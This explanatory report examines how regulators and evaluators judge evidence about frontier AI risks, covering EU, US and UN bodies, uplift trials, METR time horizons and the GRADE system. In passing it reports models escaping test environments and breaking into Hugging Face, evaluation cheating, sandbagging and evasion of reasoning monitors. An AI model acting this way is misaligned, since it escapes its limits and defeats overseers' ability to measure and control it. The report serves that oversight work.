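# How the quality of evidence is judged in AI risk evaluations for regulators

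## Who assesses frontier AI risk for governments, and what they deliver

AI risk evaluation means finding out what harm an advanced AI model could do, or help someone do, and how likely that harm is. Most of it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models whose abilities are at or near the best yet built. Private companies develop nearly all of them. Governments must decide what to require of those companies, but officials seldom have the access or specialist staff to examine a new model themselves, so they rely on assessments by scientific panels, developers, outside evaluators and a few public institutes.

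An evaluation is a test meant to help answer a question about harm, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so an evaluator might recruit people without laboratory training, give half of them the model and the other half only the open internet, set everyone a harmless task that resembles a step in the real process, and compare the two groups. Researchers call this an uplift study. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after pre-release testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices.

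A "could not rule out" finding depends on judgment as well as test scores. Someone has to decide that the harmless test task was similar enough to the dangerous one, that the testers tried hard enough, and that the remaining doubt was large enough to justify the safeguards.

### The basic terms

Decisions of this kind are evaluative judgements about how good evidence is for a given purpose, which data inform but do not settle. They concern two properties, evidence quality and evidential strength. Evidence quality is how well researchers designed, ran and reported a study or test for the question they want it to answer. Evidential strength is how much a body of evidence should change one's belief in a particular claim. A large and careful trial of last year's model may be high-quality evidence and still do little to support a claim about this year's model. A handful of rough tests can together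 support a claim more strongly than any one of them does alone, provided that they do not all share the same flaw.

Assessors also need to separate likelihood, which is how probable an outcome is, from confidence, which is how well supported that judgement is. Suppose a commuter has taken the same train every weekday for three years and found it late about one day in five, so she puts the chance of a late train tomorrow at 20%. A visitor who has never used the line also guesses 20%, because trains at home are late about that often. One bad week would barely change the commuter's estimate but might double the visitor's. A minister who reads that some risk from a new model is "low" learns the likelihood, but not whether the assessors have strong evidence, like the commuter, or weak evidence, like the visitor.

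### Four kinds of document

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis report | A panel of researchers, from existing studies | All governments, and the public | Use it as common ground in making policy; it triggers nothing by itself |
| System card or risk report | The model's developer | Customers, researchers and officials | Question it; a regulator with legal powers can demand more |
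| Outside review | An evaluator or auditor independent of the developer | The developer first, then a regulator, a company board or the public | Compare it with the developer's own account |
| Test results from a public institute | Government scientists | Officials and the developer; the public sees a part | Press for fixes, often before release |

The *International AI Safety Report* is the main example of a synthesis report. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England mandated it, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Over 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, who give only technical feedback. Civil society groups and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed drafts, but the writing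 team had full discretion over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations. Because it summarises existing research, it can be no more current than the studies available to its writers, which is a real limitation in a field where a model may be out of date within months.

Developers' own documents are quicker and closer to the evidence. A system card accompanies a new model and sets out what the company tested and what it found. In a risk report, the company also argues for a conclusion about how much risk its models pose. A safety case is a stricter, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. These documents are usually based on a safety framework, the company's plan for managing risk as its models improve. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. The weakness of all these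 documents is that the people who know most about a model work for the company that wants to sell it.

Some outside reviewers run their own tests, while others read the developer's argument and judge whether the evidence supports it. How much they can check depends on the access the developer gives them.

Public institutes test models themselves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Developers frequently give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what a model is able to do when it doesn't refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older agreements, so all five major American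 developers were now covered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The same article notes that the center, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, had no permanent legal standing, and that bills to grant it had not passed. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, does comparable testing. Its staff also serve in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*.

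### The European Union

Of the current channels, the European one gives the regulator the clearest power to compel an answer. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A Code of Practice sets out how providers can show that they comply. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter send a report on each such model, covering its risk assessment and safeguards, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

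The AI Office's enforcement powers over these providers began on 2 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates its first formal requests for information to 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, independent evaluation by outsiders and the monitoring of models already on the market. Companies can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself.

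A scientific panel set up under Article 68 of the AI Act advises the AI Office. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), their remit covers general-purpose models, systemic risks, model classification, evaluation methods and cross-border market surveillance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes the panel's two formal powers. The panel can vote by simple majority to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model, which lets the Commission demand documents, run evaluations and ask for corrective measures. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to seek information from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse the request.

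The panel is still mostly getting started. In the autumn it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about cases in which models had broken out of their test environments. In the most notorious case, two OpenAI models under test generated more than 700 agents that together broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 November, members were still scoping their initial work in areas including evaluation methods, cyber risk and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The document mentions no qualified alert.

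Those incidents also exposed a limit of the whole arrangement, since a power to demand evidence is of little use when nobody has collected it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

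There is also a gap in external review. Virkkunen describes external expert testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. Yet the European Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026) invited specialists to a workshop on how independent these evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have. The AI Office has since published a report on the workshop.

### The United States

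In the United States, government assessment of frontier AI is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order tells agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

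The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology could fall outside the order, though CAISI's agreements are wider. Government testers and the officials around them largely both write and read the results, which the developer sees "as appropriate". Outsiders have almost nothing to check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. A month later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models it covers or who has access to it. In early November the administration declined to hand over key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

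It is unclear how voluntary the system is. Within two weeks of the order, the federal government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration will regulate AI.

A second American arrangement is a White House accord that several large technology companies signed on 29 September, under which internal teams and third-party auditors check each company's controls on its models. The audit reports go to an independent committee of the company's own board, and the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external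 auditor and aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January. It is too early to say what these audits will contain, or whether officials will see them.

### The United Nations

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the widest readership but cannot compel anyone to act. The General Assembly created it by resolution 79/325 in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel presents an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every member state. The United Nations describes the panel's output as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and its findings do not need UN approval. The first report was for the Dialogue's July 2026 session in Geneva, and the next session is due in New York in 2027. For a government without its own testing institute, the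 panel's report may be the only broad assessment available.

Some experts work on more than one of these bodies. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. The membership list in Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* includes at least nine other people who appear in the *International AI Safety Report* as writers, advisers or reviewers. Such overlap is to be expected in a young field, and it helps the bodies understand one another. But policymakers should not count agreement between two of them as two independent opinions.

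### Where judgement enters

All these readers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. If a government acts early, it may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

More testing alone does not remove the difficulty, because a test result passes through many hands before anyone acts on it. If the result is the one about novices and biological weapons, people make judgements at these points on its way to a policymaker's desk:

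1. Evaluators choose a harmless task to stand in for the dangerous one, and judge how far success at the first predicts success at the second.
2. They decide when they have done enough to draw out the most the model can do, which is called capability elicitation, and whether the model behaved differently because it could tell that it was being tested.
3. Someone sets the result beside other tests, incident reports and expert opinion, and grades the whole.
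4. Where a panel is the author, its members settle on a statement that they can all put their names to, usually by a fixed date.
5. A developer or a regulator makes a threshold determination: it decides whether the model has reached a level of capability or risk that triggers action.
6. An outside reviewer, if there is one, decides whether the developer has read its own evidence fairly.
7. The authors choose words or numbers for how likely the harm is and how confident they are.
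8. Whoever writes the summary picks the findings, and the doubts, that the policymaker will actually read.

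## How strong a single test result is

Suppose evaluators give a new model a harmless task that stands in for one step in making a biological weapon. The model fails all 50 attempts, so the developer's system card lists the result as 0 out of 50. This result supports a weaker claim than that the model cannot do the task, though an official reading the entry could easily draw that conclusion. How much weaker depends on judgements that the entry leaves out.

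### What 50 failures rule out

A model that succeeds on a small share of attempts can still fail 50 times in a row by chance. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 50 straight failures is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is 5.8%. A model with any higher success rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so statisticians call 5.8% the 95% upper bound. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n attempts without a success, which gives 6% for 50 attempts. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success.

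Whether 6% is low enough depends on how many tries an attacker would get. At a success rate of 5.8%, someone who tries 20 times has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Few attackers will try 20 times if each try takes weeks of laboratory work. But if a try costs a few cents of computing, and the attacker can tell when one has worked, a 6% bound is not very reassuring.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they are not. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, gives an example. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When outcomes cluster like this, repeating a task adds little information. If the 50 failures came from five runs at each of ten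 tasks, and the model either always or never solves a given task, the evaluators have only ten observations. The upper bound on the share of such tasks that the model can solve is then about 26%.

All these bounds apply to one version of the model, with the tools, instructions and effort that the evaluators gave it.

### How hard the evaluators tried

To test a model on tasks with many steps, evaluators put it in a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and returns the result of each action. The scaffold, the wording of the instructions and the amount of computing the model may use can all change the score. A model may therefore score low because the test was poorly set up.

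METR first tries each new model on a small development set of tasks. Staff use these tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. They then run the main test on different tasks, so that they don't tune the set-up to the tasks they score. Afterwards they check whether the model had a large enough computing budget. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

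An assessor would also want to know whether scores were still rising when the evaluators stopped. If doubling the budget raised the success rate from 20% to 35%, the evaluators had not yet found the limit of what the model can do. The result is more likely to be near that limit if the last three improvements to the scaffold left the score unchanged.

How a model should be tested depends on who might misuse it. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a RAND working paper, criticises Meta's safety tests of Llama 3 on this point. Meta measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. But anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. Meta's result therefore describes the model as released and is a poor guide to what a determined user could get from it.

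### Whether the test measures the capability it names

Paskov and colleagues write that a test can mislead if its result lacks internal or external validity. A result has internal validity if it is true within the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method. It has external validity if it also holds outside that setting. External validity includes construct validity, which is how well the test's design fits the claim someone wants to make from it.

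The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, shows how the answer format can change a conclusion. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. Its newer model, o3, scored 59%, the same as the older o1, so a reader who saw only these scores would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling.

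Scores also mean little without a comparison. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests, and the differences on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

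Even if the test is sound and the model beats the experts, a high score is a reason to investigate further but only weak evidence that a novice with the model could build anything harmful. Experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice might not know what to ask or might not notice when an answer is wrong. A written test also doesn't involve practical work such as keeping cells alive for several weeks.

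### Why failures are harder to read than successes

A single success usually shows that a model can do a task, because evaluators can read the transcript and check the solution. If the model succeeds only once in 50 attempts, its success rate is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 11%.

Successes can also mislead, because the model may have seen the answer in training, found a loophole in the scoring, or had a lenient grader. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that its evaluation of GPT-5 found many cases of cheating. Evaluators can often catch these problems by reading the record of what the model did, though memorised answers are harder to spot.

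Fifty failures leave much less to examine. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused the task, had a broken tool, or needed a better prompt. It may even have recognised the test and failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging requires evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. A model with this ability might hide a dangerous skill or behave better than it would with real users.

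Running more attempts cannot rule out that a capable model failed deliberately, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the model can do the dangerous task. A capable model that tries would have a 5% chance of failing all 50 attempts, and an incapable one would always fail. After 50 failures, the assessor should put the chance that the model is capable at about 2%. If there is also a one-in-five chance that a capable model would recognise the test and fail deliberately, the same 50 failures leave that figure at about 9%, and even a million failures would leave it near 8%. To reduce it further, the assessor has to find out whether the model was trying. The same arithmetic applies if there is instead a one-in-five chance that the evaluators used a scaffold in which no model could have succeeded.

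METR used another AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning, and concluded that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. This is better evidence than the scores alone, but it depends on the model's written reasoning accurately reflecting what drives its behaviour, and on OpenAI's answers about its own product. METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models improved.

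Findings in 2026 system cards make both kinds of check less reliable. They include more frequent signs that a new model detects that it is being evaluated, and greater success at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither finding shows that a model hid a dangerous ability, but an assessor should give repeated failures less weight than the same failures from a model that showed no such signs.

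### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift study in a working laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI tools, which were blocked.

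Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

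| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Typical task, estimated from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

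The P value is the probability of getting a result at least this favourable to the AI group if the models had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when P is below 0.05. The main result had a P value of 0.759, far above that threshold.

The trial's finding of no significant difference does not show that the models had no effect. The trial did not rule out the size of effect it was designed to detect. The interval for the main result runs from a cut of about three quarters in the completion rate to a rate more than two and a half times as high. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that the models would raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of about 2.1. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, a ratio of about 2.3. Both ratios lie inside the interval.

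Only nine participants finished, so a few more completions in either group would have changed the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the internet group's low completion rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The pooled analysis puts the probability of some benefit on a typical task at 85.5%, but the researchers devised it after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. The significant result for cell growth also needs caution because it excludes 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Randomisation made the groups comparable at the start, but the people who stayed may not be.

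A regulator could fairly conclude that mid-2025 models did not give novices a very large advantage under these conditions. The trial also gives good reason to doubt that high scores on biology tests carry over directly to laboratory work, because Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for those scores. The trial doesn't show that the models were useless to novices, or how much they would help a trained biologist.

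It is also hard to tell how fully the participants used what the models could offer. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Yet people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The tasks were easier than a real project in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one process.

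The trial is high-quality evidence, but its strength is limited for a decision about a model released in December 2026. Its participants started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and several generations of models have been released since.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time that the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon measures difficulty, and does not mean that the model works unattended for that long.

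The estimate starts with people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a type of average on which one very slow attempt has less influence. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's guess. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The formula in METR (2026), a note on how modelling choices affect the results, can be written as

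p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

The slope matters to anyone who needs reliable performance. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These figures imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.58, so the model's predicted success rate on an eight-hour task is still about 43%.

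METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It randomly redraws the tasks and attempts many times, refits the curve each time, and measures how much the estimate varies. The intervals often run from half the estimate to double it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

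The main problem was a shortage of hard tasks. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR could not say where the model's ability ended because it had few failures at the top of the range. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, had already counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for leading models, few enough that one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a score. In May 2026 METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

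METR also tested how far reasonable changes to the analysis would move the figures:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Opus 4.6 falls from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to 9 |
| Use another plausible curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
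| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Leading models fall by perhaps 30%, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

The result for tasks under 15 minutes is strange because the model's score falls when its record improves. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the estimate for long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the estimate is lower. In a separate note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes a related problem in which a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

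Most of the alternatives that METR tried would lower the recent estimates, but other choices raise them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis with public code, includes the failed human attempts that METR's average leaves out. Leaving them out may understate how hard the tasks are, and including them raises the horizons by 28–47%. The estimated rate of progress depends much less on such choices, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. That makes sense, since an error that affects all models alike moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

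However, a tenfold increase in time horizon on METR's scale is much easier from three minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones.

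#### How far the tasks resemble real work

Most of METR's tasks come from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work usually involves other people, shifting goals and results that someone has to judge. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of humans so small and unrepresentative, that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the measure. METR acknowledges many of the differences between its tasks and real work. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

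The human times also need careful interpretation. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, but someone who already knows the project would often be much faster.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest how large the gap between test results and performance on real work may be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On METR's tasks, a model released eight months earlier had a 50% success rate at a task length of about 12 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Estimates that extend METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer.

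These comparisons mix different tasks and different ways of estimating human time. Naam says an expert's familiarity with the work might explain a factor of up to ten, which would still leave a gap of three or four times. Witkin's conclusion seems too strong, because the success rate at OpenAI also rose quickly, from 23% to 46% on the two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October. A regulator can reasonably use the time horizon as evidence that models are improving fast at well-defined technical work, but it is poor evidence of the length of job a company could hand to an agent.

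METR has since broadened its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new results for public models. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks are closer to real research, but they are often harder to score consistently because the scores depend on the opinions of a few experts.

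### Who produced the result

A company selling a model can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything, either by ending work on the scaffold early or by running several versions of a test and publishing the one that looks best. Because half-hearted testing causes models to fail tasks, an assessor should examine the developer's effort most closely when a result suggests that a model is safe.

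Outside evaluators also have ties to the AI industry. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR is funded mainly by private philanthropies and that AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. METR also decides which models to test, and says its published results are not a complete record of the most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, helped fund the novice trial. It had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

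The trial's procedure protects its result from bias. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before participants began, and their statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. After the study ended, they lowered the threshold for success at producing the virus, but they still did not know the group assignments, so they could not have chosen a threshold to favour either group.

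### What a reader needs in order to check

An outside reader can make these judgements only if the evaluators publish enough detail. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test is relevant to, how evaluators built and scored the test, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model performed, how humans performed, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

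Audit cards, another format researchers have proposed, focus on the circumstances of an evaluation. They record who the evaluators were, what conflicts of interest they had, how much access the developer gave them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. A reader would need both kinds of information to judge the result of 0 out of 50.

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On any single test, the Gemini report at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the Claude report no more than 11 of 23. The o3 report ranged from 8 of 22 on one test to 11 of 20 on another. Companies could improve their reports a good deal by copying one another, since a report that combined the best example of each practice from the three would at least partly meet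 16 of 23 criteria and fully meet eight.

These scores have limits. STREAM did not yet exist when the companies wrote the reports, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. All three also helped write the checklist, and Righetti is a senior author of the novice trial. They invited the companies to dispute the scores and acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently. A high score would show only that a developer had described its test well, and a fully documented test can still be a bad one.

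No report even partly met any of the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question from a test or described elicitation in full. None stated what results would have changed the company's conclusion about risk, so a reader cannot tell whether any score would have counted against the model. The missing detail on elicitation matters most for a result like 0 out of 50, which could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators did not try hard enough to elicit it. Companies may fear that publishing these details would help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies give the full details to an independent third party, who can check them and say publicly whether the elicitation followed best practice.

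## How separate pieces of evidence are combined and graded

A regulator rarely has only one test result. The file on a new model may contain a trial with novices, a dozen benchmark scores (results on fixed sets of test questions), some incident reports and the developer's interpretation of them all. To combine these into one graded conclusion, assessors can use a rating system from medicine, update a probability as each result arrives, or write out the argument for safety and look for weak steps.

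### GRADE

Health agencies also have to combine and grade separate pieces of evidence when they decide whether a treatment works. Many of them, including the World Health Organization, use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes four grades for the evidence on any one outcome: high, moderate, low and very low. A high grade means the raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the one the studies found. A very low grade means the true effect is probably quite different from the one the studies found.

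Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to get a treatment with people who did not, starts at low. Raters then consider five reasons to lower the grade:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- inconsistency, when studies of the same question get clearly different results
- indirectness, when the people, treatment, comparison or outcome in the studies differ from those the decision is about
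- imprecision, when the studies are too small to pin down the effect
- publication bias, when researchers or sponsors have probably held back unwelcome results

Each reason can lower the grade by one or two levels. The grade cannot fall below "very low", however many reasons there are, according to NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's medical research council.

Raters can also raise the grade of observational evidence if the effect is too large for other differences between the groups to explain, if it increases with the dose, or if the likely biases would all make it look smaller than it is. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, keep only the first two criteria in a simplified version of the system. They suggest considering a rise of one level when a treatment more than doubles or halves a risk, and two levels when it changes the risk more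 than fivefold.

A dose effect can be misleading. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but those people also smoked more, and smoking was the cause. Similarly, if novices do better with each new generation of AI models, the models may be giving more help, or the evaluators may have become better at teaching people to use them.

### Grading a claim about novices

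Suppose a regulator wants to grade the claim that a model released in December 2026 gives novices meaningful help in making a dangerous virus. GRADE raters first write down the exact question. Here the people are novices without laboratory training, the treatment is the new model plus the internet, the comparison is the internet alone, and the outcome is a dangerous virus.

The raters also need to define "meaningful". In medicine, they can use the minimal important difference, which is the smallest effect that matters to patients. *Core GRADE 2* offers this as one target for the rating. For AI help to novices, the regulator would have to choose a figure, such as a doubling of the success rate.

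The most direct evidence is the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices. A rater might work through it like this:

| Step | Judgement | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Randomised trial | Starts at high |
| Risk of bias | Staff judged samples without knowing the group, and the main result counts everyone who enrolled | None |
| Inconsistency | With one trial, there is nothing to compare | None |
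| Indirectness | The models are several generations old, and harmless tasks stand in for the dangerous one | Down one or two |
| Imprecision | Only nine people finished, and the interval runs from a large drop to more than a doubling | Down one or two |
| Publication bias | The researchers registered the trial in advance and published a null result | None |

Raters who take off one level for indirectness and one for imprecision grade the evidence "low", and those who take off two levels for one of these and one for the other grade it "very low". Both grades describe how confident the raters are in the evidence, but a minister who sees "very low" next to a biological risk could easily mistake it for the likelihood of that risk.

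The grade also depends on the claim. The same data give firmer support to the statement that mid-2025 models did not triple the completion rate. Raters would have less reason to mark that statement down, because it concerns the models the researchers used and a tripling is above the upper limit of the trial's interval, 2.62.

GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook* uses "quality", "strength" and "certainty" of evidence interchangeably. A single grade therefore mixes the quality of the evidence with its strength, so a reader also has to look at the reasons for lowering the grade.

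### Where GRADE fits badly

AI models change faster than anyone can run trials. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in medicine during the covid-19 pandemic. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths. The omicron variant then replaced earlier variants, and laboratory tests showed that the drugs neutralised it much less effectively. A World Health Organization panel decided that the original trials were now only very indirect evidence, and strongly recommended against the drugs.

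The panel used quick laboratory tests to judge whether the old trials' results still applied, rather than discarding the trials because of their age. AI assessors could do something similar by giving the old and new models the same short tests before deciding how much weight to give an earlier trial. Newer models are usually more capable, so an earlier trial is more likely to understate a new model's abilities than to overstate them. If an old trial found that a model helped novices, that is still a reason for concern about its successor, but a finding of no help offers little reassurance.

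A second difficulty is that most AI evidence does not come from trials. A benchmark has no novice participants or comparison group, and its score is what medical researchers call a surrogate outcome, a measurement used in place of the outcome people care about. Most bodies of AI evidence would therefore get a very low grade. Ten careful benchmarks and one anecdote might get the same grade, which would give a regulator little help in choosing between them.

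Guyatt and colleagues warn against ignoring weak evidence. They point out that even very low certainty evidence is better than none, and that guideline writers sometimes report "no evidence" when they have only looked for direct evidence.

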